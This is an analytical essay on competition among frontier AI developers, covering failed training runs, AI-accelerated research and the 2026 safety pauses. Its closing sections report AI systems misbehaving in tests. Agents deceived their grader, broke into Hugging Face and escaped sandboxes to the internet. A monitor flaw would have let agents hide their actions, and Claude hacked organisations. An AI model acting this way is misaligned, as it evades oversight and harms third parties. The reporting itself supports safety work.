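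| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | New pretraining run | Its Pro version led the ECI in June | – |
| Microsoft, MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | Microsoft's first in-house reasoning model | Behind the leaders | Reinforcement learning collapsed several times |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Scale undisclosed | Took the ECI lead | – |

### The early runs

GPT-4 is the best example of a large run that went to plan. OpenAI predicted its final loss from far smaller models and called the run unusually stable. But the company had first spent two years rebuilding its training software and used GPT-3.5 as a test run of the new system, which exposed bugs it could fix before GPT-4.

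OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems, but it couldn't forecast every ability. In one test, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible when it was made, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse at this as they got larger, but GPT-4 did very well.

Google's PaLM was less predictable. Its loss jumped about 20 times, sometimes late in training, which Google had not seen in the smaller models. After each jump, engineers restarted training from about 100 steps before it and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data. The same batches caused no jump when the engineers used them at a different point in training, so the data alone was not the cause.

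Meta's logbook for OPT-175B describes two months of training on 992 chips, during which hardware faults forced at least 35 manual restarts and took more than 100 machines out of service. When the loss diverged, the team lowered the learning rate and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

Two years later, Meta trained Llama 3 405B on more than 16 times as many chips. Hardware still failed, but practice had made each failure much less disruptive. Only three of the run's 419 interruptions needed much human effort, because software handled the rest, and the chips spent over 90 per cent of the time on useful training.

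### The disappointments of 2024 and 2025

GPT-4.5 performed roughly as the scaling laws predicted but still disappointed. In an interview that OpenAI published in April 2025, three of the model's builders told Sam Altman that they had begun planning it about two years earlier. They said they reached their target of ten times GPT-4's effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as well as more calculation, but took longer than planned. They had started the run with some problems unsolved. Several puzzling errors had the same cause, a rare bug in a standard software library's function for adding numbers.

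Altman has confirmed that GPT-4.5 was the model known inside OpenAI as Orion. In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs for Orion, and that each had fallen short of its researchers' hopes. In the podcast episode *The Pre-Training Wall and the Treadmill After It*, Bell repeats reports that OpenAI had meant Orion to be GPT-5 and had spent $500 million on the first run.

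OpenAI's test results explain much of the disappointment with GPT-4.5. It solved 37 per cent of the problems on a 2024 mathematics competition, against 9 per cent for GPT-4o, but OpenAI's far cheaper reasoning model, o3-mini, solved 87 per cent. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and withdrew it from its developer service in less than five months. The training run had worked, but OpenAI had meanwhile found a better use for the compute. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

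Less is known about OpenAI's next attempts at pretraining. The Information reported in November 2025 that OpenAI was developing a model codenamed Shallotpeat, partly to fix bugs in the company's pretraining. The same month, SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pretraining run for a widely released frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. An attempt before Shallotpeat may have failed completely, but the evidence for that is little better than rumour.

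Outside analysts have looked for traces of these runs by asking OpenAI's models about events from each month. A dip in accuracy can show where the original training data ends and where OpenAI later added newer material. The analysts infer that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 probably share one original pretraining run. GPT-5.2 seems to come from a different run, and it answers questions about events between mid-2024 and mid-2025 unusually badly. Its training on this material may have gone wrong, or it may have learned the facts but fail to use them.

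If the analysts are right, OpenAI led the ECI for about half of 2025 with models built on a base model from 2024. A developer can evidently stay competitive for a while despite trouble with pretraining if it has another way to improve its models, as OpenAI did with reinforcement learning.

Meta had no such success. In April 2025 it announced Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training, and claimed that the model already beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests. Behemoth was a *mixture of experts*, a model divided into many parts, only a few of which work on each token. It had nearly 2 trillion parameters and used 288 billion of them for each token.

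Meta never released Llama 4 Behemoth. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that engineers were struggling to improve the model enough to justify a launch. SemiAnalysis blamed several technical decisions. Meta had saved compute by making the model process long texts in separate chunks, which could break reasoning that spanned more than one chunk. Partway through the run, it had also changed how the model assigned tokens to experts. These explanations fit the result, but they come from outside the company.

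The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train the successor to R1 on Huawei's chips. The company reportedly couldn't complete a successful run on them, even with help from a team of Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips for training. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, 15 months after R1, but we don't know how much of that wait was due to the problems with Huawei's chips.

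### The gains of 2026

The next round of large runs went much better, as far as outsiders can tell. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 77.8 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a demanding test of software engineering, compared with 53.4 per cent for Opus 4.6 two months earlier. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model and charged five times as much for it as for Opus 4.6. The price suggests a larger model, and a draft announcement that leaked in March described one, but we can't infer from either how much compute Anthropic used.

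Bell quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as calling "Spud", apparently GPT-5.5's codename, "a new base, a new pre-train" with perhaps two years of research behind it. Those two years include OpenAI's reported failures. The Information reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was applying lessons from its repaired pretraining to a bigger model. If that model was GPT-5.5, the successful run depended on lessons from unsuccessful ones, contrary to the sixth premise.

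GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026. OpenAI's published loss figures fell that year, which is good evidence that its pretraining had improved, but the fall doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better methods. Outsiders don't know how much compute went into any of these three models.

The gains were large but came at about the usual pace. GPT-6 Astra scored 16 points higher on the ECI than GPT-5 had 13 months earlier, close to the average gain of 14 points a year. None of the three runs gave its developer a lead that rivals couldn't close, since OpenAI and Anthropic stayed close together for most of 2026.

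### Microsoft's late start

Microsoft relied mainly on OpenAI's models until 2025, when it began testing its own large language models. Dataconomy's *microsoft trained mai 1 on 15000 nvidia h100 gpus* (2025) reports that an early one, MAI-1-preview, ranked 13th for text on LMArena, a voting site now called Arena.

*MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from Microsoft AI in June 2026, describes the company's next attempt in unusual detail. The model has about a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for each token. Microsoft trained it on 33.5 trillion tokens, using up to 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, only a third as much as GPT-4.

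Microsoft prepared for its large run with what it calls a scaling ladder, a series of models of increasing size. It tested each proposed change at several sizes, because many improvements that help a small model fade in a larger one. The final design was the fifth major version. Microsoft had already trained an earlier version, with 23 billion active parameters, on 30 trillion tokens, so its engineers had practised at nearly full scale.

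The main pretraining run went smoothly. The loss jumped several times early on, mostly on programming data, when too many tokens went to a few of the experts, but it recovered each time without human help. The system did useful work for 90 per cent of the run and lost the other 51 hours, which implies that the run lasted about three weeks. The largest single loss of time, 18 hours, came from chips running more slowly than they should have.

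Reinforcement learning gave Microsoft more trouble. One program ran the model to produce answers while another adjusted its parameters, and the two calculated the model's probabilities slightly differently. The differences built up over thousands of steps until the model's performance suddenly collapsed. Engineers often couldn't fix this by restoring a copy from shortly before the collapse, because the damage had already begun to spread through the parameters.

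They also rescued the work by collecting about a million pieces of successful reasoning that the model had produced before it collapsed, training a healthy earlier copy on them, and restarting reinforcement learning from that copy. Collapses became rarer as they improved the software.

The finished model was good, but Microsoft said it "does not lead the field". The table compares some of its scores with those Anthropic and OpenAI reported for models from early 2026.

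| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97.0% | 99.8% | – |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.2% | 91.3% | 92.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 52.8% | 53.4% | 57.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks on a command line) | 46.0% | 65.4% | 75.1% |

On SWE-Bench Pro, Microsoft was about four months behind Anthropic's Opus models, but Mythos Preview was already far ahead of both. On the older SWE-bench Verified, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 scored 73.5 per cent, a little below the best score of mid-2025, which puts Microsoft almost a year behind. Potential customers might care more about blind comparisons, in which human raters preferred Opus 4.6 in 52 per cent of cases and Microsoft's model in 43 per cent.

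Microsoft got this far without distilling other companies' models, so distillation can't be the only way for a late entrant to catch up. But Microsoft isn't a typical newcomer, because it has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026).

Ehsan (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*, reports that Microsoft next pretrained MAI-Base-2 on about 16,000 GB200 chips for 38 days. If Microsoft again used about 20 per cent of its chips' rated speed, as in its previous run, this run took about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times as much as MAI-Thinking-1 and slightly more than GPT-4.

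Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, reportedly told staff that the model beat the one behind GPT-5.6 using a quarter of the compute. That would put OpenAI's run at roughly 10^26 FLOP. There is little other evidence of the run's size, but this estimate depends on a secondhand boast and our assumption about chip use. The comparison covered only how well the models predicted text. Microsoft hadn't finished the later stages of training in October, and OpenAI has since reached a much lower loss.

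In November Microsoft released several specialised models. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) claims that MAI Code 2 reaches 98 per cent of the coding quality of GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 per cent of the price. These are Microsoft's own figures, and OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2, on the same day. According to The Korea Times' *Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity as it takes on Anthropic* (2026), Suleyman told Reuters that the achievement was the system for producing models. He has a point, because a developer with a reliable process can withstand an occasional bad run.

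### What a failure costs

Ordinary engineering faults in pretraining have delayed training runs by hours or days, while developers restart the machines or go back to a saved copy of the model. Nothing suggests that the faults during the training of PaLM or Llama 3 changed the order of the leading developers. New hardware is riskier, as DeepSeek apparently found, and so is reinforcement learning when a developer can't simply go back to a saved copy.

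Mistakes in method have set developers back much more. A developer may not recognise one until it has finished the run and tested the model, after committing months of work and its best chips. OpenAI's trouble with pretraining coincided with the loss of its lead to Google, whose Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5 in November 2025. OpenAI was narrowly ahead again by June 2026. Meta fared worse. It had one of the best open-weight models in mid-2024, but Chinese developers now make most of the strongest ones.

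Since GPT-4, companies have typically held the lead for about three months at a time. A failure that delays a company by six months is therefore more than enough to change the order, but starting a run a few weeks early is not. Past runs give some support to the premises about predicting loss and running many chips together. They give much less support to the idea that developers need no lessons from earlier large attempts, because GPT-4, GPT-5.5 and MAI-Thinking-1 all seem to have benefited from such lessons.

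### The missing failures

The public record probably makes large runs look more reliable than they are, because companies announce good models to win customers but have little reason to announce bad ones. Suppose developers make 20 runs and half fail. If they publish all 10 successes and the press discovers two of the failures, outsiders will see 10 successes in 12 attempts and estimate a success rate of 83 per cent, when the true rate is 50 per cent.

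In June 2024 Anthropic said that it would release Claude 3.5 Opus later that year, but it never did. Bloomberg reported in November that the model was better than its predecessor, but by less than expected given its size and cost. SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic had found the model useful for producing training data. A training run that leads to a disappointing product could therefore still improve the company's next model.

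Companies can also choose a model's name after seeing its results. If OpenAI did intend Orion to be GPT-5, calling it GPT-4.5 made a failed attempt at a new generation look like a modest upgrade. But a training run hasn't necessarily failed just because the company didn't release the model. OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra and then shelved it over safety concerns.

Press reports are also biased toward trouble, because trouble at a famous company makes a better story than a run that went to plan. Their sources may know about only one part of a project, or have left the company on bad terms. The most detailed technical accounts, from Google, Meta and Microsoft, describe models that were not clearly the best in the world. The developers now in the lead say much less about how their runs went.

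Failures also take longer than successes to become public. The Wall Street Journal's report on Orion appeared about a year and a half after OpenAI began the project's first large run. If a run went badly wrong at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in the summer of 2026, outsiders might not hear about it until 2028.

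## Whether automated research turns a small lead into a large one

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, follow the same path, with Birch always three months behind. If AI makes Alder's research ten times as fast, it will do the same for Birch three months later, so the calendar lead stays at three months. But that lead now amounts to as much progress as 30 months of research produced before.

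The table shows how this would change the gap between their models on the ECI, using Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for the old pace.

| Pace of progress | Old-pace progress in a three-month lead | Gap on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 3 months | 3.5 points |
| 2 times | 6 months | 7 points |
| 5 times | 15 months | 17.5 points |
| 10 times | 30 months | 35 points |

A gap of 35 points is about the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and GPT-6 Astra at its launch in September 2026. These figures are for progress as a whole, whereas the speed-ups in *AI 2027* apply only to algorithms, so they would widen the gap by less.

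The gap shrinks again if the fast period ends. When Alder has made the easy discoveries and returns to the old pace, Birch still has three fast months left, after which it is only 3.5 points behind. To keep its larger lead, Alder would have to use its temporary advantage to gain something lasting, such as long contracts for scarce chips.

### What changes the calendar lead

The two companies will progress at different rates if one has better AI to help with its research. Suppose Alder is ahead by three months' worth of progress at the old pace. Its private model doubles its pace, while Birch's weaker model raises Birch's to only 1.5 times the old pace. At first, Birch needs two months to reach Alder's present level. A year later, Alder has made 24 months' worth of progress and Birch 18, so the gap has tripled to nine months' worth, which would take Birch six months to cover.

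A small lead is more likely to become a large one if the leader withholds its best models, because rivals then can't use them in their own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes three models that Anthropic had not released, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026 and Model 4 in September or October. It had therefore had Model 2 for at least three months when METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, on 5 November. One of the three models may have become Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November.

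Leaks shrink the calendar lead, and so can a shortage of compute for experiments. Imagine a project in which people spend 80 per cent of the time on work that AI can speed up, and the other 20 per cent waiting for experiments that it can't. If AI does its part k times as fast, the whole project's speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/k)

If Birch's AI works ten times as fast as a person, Birch's project goes 3.6 times as fast. If Alder's AI works 100 times as fast as a person, Alder's project goes 4.8 times as fast. Alder's project is then only about a third faster than Birch's, although its AI is ten times as fast. However fast the AI, the project's speed-up could not exceed 5. Alder would gain more from extra chips, or from AI that chose better experiments and so needed fewer of them.

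### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI has published more about its own use of AI in research than any other developer in this comparison. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of coding-agent work for every day of human work. Each researcher who ran experiments was also running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company's compute had grown too, which alone would have allowed more experiments.

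The September report also estimates how often agents succeed. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task that researchers had given to agents would have taken a person, and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Many of the successes involved human intervention. A person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken someone four to eight hours.

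A second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents succeed on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied greatly by type of work. The table also includes two figures from the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

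| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running models and serving users | 25% |

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in the tasks researchers delegate. If half the tasks were monitoring and half were writing code to run models, the average success rate would be 52 per cent. If researchers delegated four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would be 68 per cent, even though the agents had not improved. The figures could also understate the improvement, since researchers may give harder tasks to agents they have come to trust.

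Spending on agents has grown even faster than their success rate. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth. These figures measure how much OpenAI puts into research, and they could rise without a matching rise in discoveries.

OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its people. If a team's output rises no faster than its compute, losing 30 per cent of the compute reduces output by at most 30 per cent. The compute answer would then imply that agents make a team at most about 1.4 times as productive. People may be poor at answering hypothetical questions, but the result is a useful rough check on claims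 of larger gains.

OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its latest models came from. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), the pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. They said they had developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

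This is a small sign that AI is contributing to research judgement, which Lifland expects to matter more than coding. But the effect on OpenAI's results seems modest so far. On the company's own version of the ECI, its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17 per cent faster than Epoch's figure of 14. Even that comparison is doubtful, because OpenAI's models score higher on the company's version than on Epoch's. An average over more than a year could also hide a recent acceleration. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its pretraining loss in 2026 only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

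### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026. Infobae explains that this means Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran without human involvement. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, and those models may overrate Claude's work.

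According to thezvi, the forecaster Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures and concluded that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection assumes the remaining work will be no harder to automate than the work Claude has already taken over. OpenAI's uneven success rates suggest it could be much harder.

METR's investigation is better evidence of what this help has achieved. It ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 important staff members and examined data on training compute, more efficient methods, staff numbers and unreleased models' scores.

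METR relied mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year, Anthropic had made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at its old pace. Overall, METR judged that the pace on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

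METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from increasing its training compute faster than before. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, and thought other causes had mattered a lot in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the rise, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7.

Staff using the best internal model gave a much higher figure for their own work, saying in informal polls in October that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and one person's speed-up is not the same as the whole company's. Both results could be roughly right if AI made about half of Anthropic's research work 12 times as fast, and the other half was waiting for experiments and other things that AI couldn't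 speed up.

Anthropic's own estimates have been a little lower than METR's. The company put the speed-up at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and later at about 1.7 in its technical report on Haiku 5.5. Neither figure shows the doubling of progress that Anthropic's safety policy calls dramatic acceleration. METR got a higher number by including newer models that Anthropic had not released. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has probably crossed that threshold. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

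Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He may be right, but the secrecy also protects any lead Anthropic has.

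There are also doubts about the comparison itself. METR acknowledges that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier, which is easier than advancing it. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, since a company can also spend more on people, data and experiments.

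Public scores don't show Anthropic pulling away. Its best ECI score seems to have risen at more than twice the usual pace between June and November 2026, but OpenAI's best score was about the same as Anthropic's in both months. Anthropic was behind OpenAI in October 2025, so its faster progress has apparently brought it level.

### Google and the real length of tasks

Google has published less than OpenAI. Its Gemini 4 Argon release included a chart of how often AI succeeded at internal tasks of different lengths, but the chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

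A large speedup in one part of AI research can produce a much smaller speedup overall. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests programs, had made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

Naam used the charts from Google and OpenAI to estimate the longest tasks at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time. He got about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He bases his objection to forecasts such as *AI 2027* on these figures.

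Part of the difference comes from how people measure task length. METR's benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster. The 80 per cent standard is also strict. OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, so they probably succeed half the time on tasks of around two hours. A researcher who can quickly check the answer may gain a lot from an agent that fails half the time, but an automated researcher working without supervision would need to be much more reliable.

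### Two tests of AI as a researcher

Companies mostly count defined tasks that their own staff chose. Two outside tests gave agents more freedom. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team based at Princeton gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and six days to work. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

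The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and stopped with more than half their budget for AI models unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their work, they mostly added caveats instead of trying something else. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The agents were also older than the models Anthropic and OpenAI use now.

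METR designed the other test to compare people and AI by cost. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR calculates an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value only below that budget.

METR tested AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two through 82 improvements. METR estimated that each further 1 per cent reduction took a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. It let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each. GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300.

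By that measure, AI was good value for small improvements but not for a long research programme. The contest was already highly optimised, so further improvements were hard for anyone to find, and METR's estimate of the cost of human labour is very uncertain. But the test counts the costs of AI, labour and computing in the same currency, which makes it more useful than a success rate for deciding whether AI can replace researchers.

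### Whether faster research keeps getting faster

Even if AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, that pace may not keep rising. The feedback loop sustains itself only if each improvement in AI adds more research capacity than the next one needs, which is the condition Lifland described.

Automated research could greatly widen a lead. Suppose that one developer, Alder, stays three months ahead of another, Birch, and that doubling the efficiency of AI software takes six months at first. Alder's software is initially about 40 per cent more efficient than Birch's. If each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, Birch will have completed eight doublings after about two years, but Alder will have completed 12 and have software 16 times as efficient as Birch's. If each doubling takes 20 per cent longer instead, Birch will need about eight years to complete eight doublings, and Alder's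 software will then be only about 8 per cent more efficient.

Researchers disagree about which case is closer to the truth. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimated that, once AI could do all AI research, there would be about a 60 per cent chance of software improvements compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of them compressing more than ten. A three-month lead would then equal at least nine months of progress at the earlier pace in the first case, and at least 30 months in the second. Both probabilities depend on guesses about how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

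The main uncertainty is how much a limited supply of compute for experiments would slow automated research. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well extra research labour can replace compute, using data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024. They found that labour could replace compute easily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all when they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. If the second result is right, a company with millions of automated researchers would soon be held back by a shortage of chips.

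METR saw no evidence that shortages of ideas, compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. This gives some support to the expectation that the loop will continue, but METR says it is not confident, and it changed its mind about the possible limits several times during the investigation. The rise in the estimated speed-up from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 is also inconclusive, because all three figures lie within METR's range of uncertainty and the last rise came from adding new models to the calculation.

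### How outsiders could tell that one was pulling away

Better models have made progress harder to measure. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence of where the model's ability ended. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours.

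Experiments with programmers have become harder too. METR used to compare how long people took to finish tasks with and without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) reports that expecting AI to speed up some of the work affected this comparison, and that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once. If someone runs four agents for an hour and all succeed, each task took an hour, but the person finished four.

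The developers' own figures measure different things and can't show who is ahead.

| Developer | Measure | Latest figure | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two-to-four-hour tasks that agents complete without help | 46% (October 2026) | Staff choose which tasks to delegate |
| Anthropic | AI research and development that Claude leads under supervision | 26% (August 2026) | Anthropic's own models make the ratings |
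| Google | Task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time | About 9 minutes, by Naam's reading | One period only |

OpenAI's 46 per cent covers only tasks of a certain length that researchers gave to agents, while Anthropic's 26 per cent is a share of all its AI research and development, so the higher figure doesn't mean that OpenAI's research is more automated. A high success rate could also mean either that a company's agents are good or that its staff give them easy tasks.

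Pachocki proposes shared measurements of loss, which would make pretraining easier to compare but wouldn't measure what models learn afterwards. It would be better for outside evaluators to test every developer's best internal model on the same secret set of research tasks. They would also need to record when each model finished training, so that different release policies didn't distort the result.

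A growing gap in points would not be enough to show that Alder is pulling away from Birch, because the gap can grow tenfold while Alder's lead in time stays the same. Alder would be pulling away if it reached one level three months before Birch and a higher level six months before Birch. But nobody can measure the lead at the higher level until Birch reaches it too, and by then the warning may be too late to be useful.

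The rates of improvement would give an earlier sign. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI start level and both measure progress on the same index. If Anthropic improves at 1.9 times Epoch's usual pace, or about 27 points a year, and OpenAI improves by 16.4 points a year, Anthropic will be about ten points ahead after a year. OpenAI would need more than seven months to gain that many points at its own pace.

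## Whether the leader would slow down or be stopped

In a close race, a developer that pauses alone can lose first place, while a pause by all developers roughly preserves the order. Suppose there are two developers, Alder and Birch, and Alder is three months ahead when it stops training for six weeks to repair its security. If Birch keeps training, Alder loses half its lead. If both stop for six weeks, Alder is still three months ahead when they start again.

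A shared pause would still favour some developers somewhat. Data centre construction would continue, so the developer with the most chips on order would gain, as would anyone outside the agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A year-long American pause could use up that lead, though Chinese developers would also have fewer new American models to learn from.

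A company that stops training delays its next model for everyone, including its own researchers, while one that only holds back a release loses sales but can still use the model for research. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's view that research is unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Holding back releases wouldn't slow a developer whose AI does its own research.

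### The delays of 2026

In July OpenAI tested how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* describes how the agents found a way to communicate, broke into Hugging Face (a site where developers share AI models), and then tried to deceive the program grading them. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

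On 20 September, another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents escaped their sealed test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

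Outside evaluators had found other weaknesses. In a pilot review, METR and the safety research group Redwood Research discovered a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

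OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set in internal tests.

Anthropic had similar trouble. In July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, it disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. At the end of August it said it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, while other training continued. On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay, though no incident had prompted this one. Anthropic would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November and move more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

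| Developer | What it held back | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks in August |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |
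| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |

The August pause did not visibly set OpenAI back, since GPT-6 Astra took first place on the ECI in early September. That model was probably far along by August, so any setback would have affected later models.

The autumn delays may have changed the order for a few weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI were level on 23 October. If GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor, releasing it that month would probably have put OpenAI ahead. Instead, Anthropic led for eight days in November until GPT-6.2 Astra apparently drew level. If the pause delayed that model by its full 11 days, OpenAI would otherwise have released it on 6 November, three days before Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's caution may have kept it from reaching that level first, though it stayed near the front.

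Anthropic's six-week delay is too recent to show up in the rankings. At the usual pace of 14 ECI points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, or about three at twice that pace. Amodei calls the delay substantial, and because a company typically leads for only about three months, it could decide who is ahead next spring. But the delay covers only pretraining, which SemiAnalysis expected to use a small share of Anthropic's compute by late 2026. Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November.

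Public rankings may also become a worse guide to Anthropic's position. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile blog post summarising Amodei's announcement, reports that the company has stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

### What the companies have promised

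Amodei first called for a slowdown on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI was improving faster than developers could learn to control it, and proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and eventually an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI would do the same.

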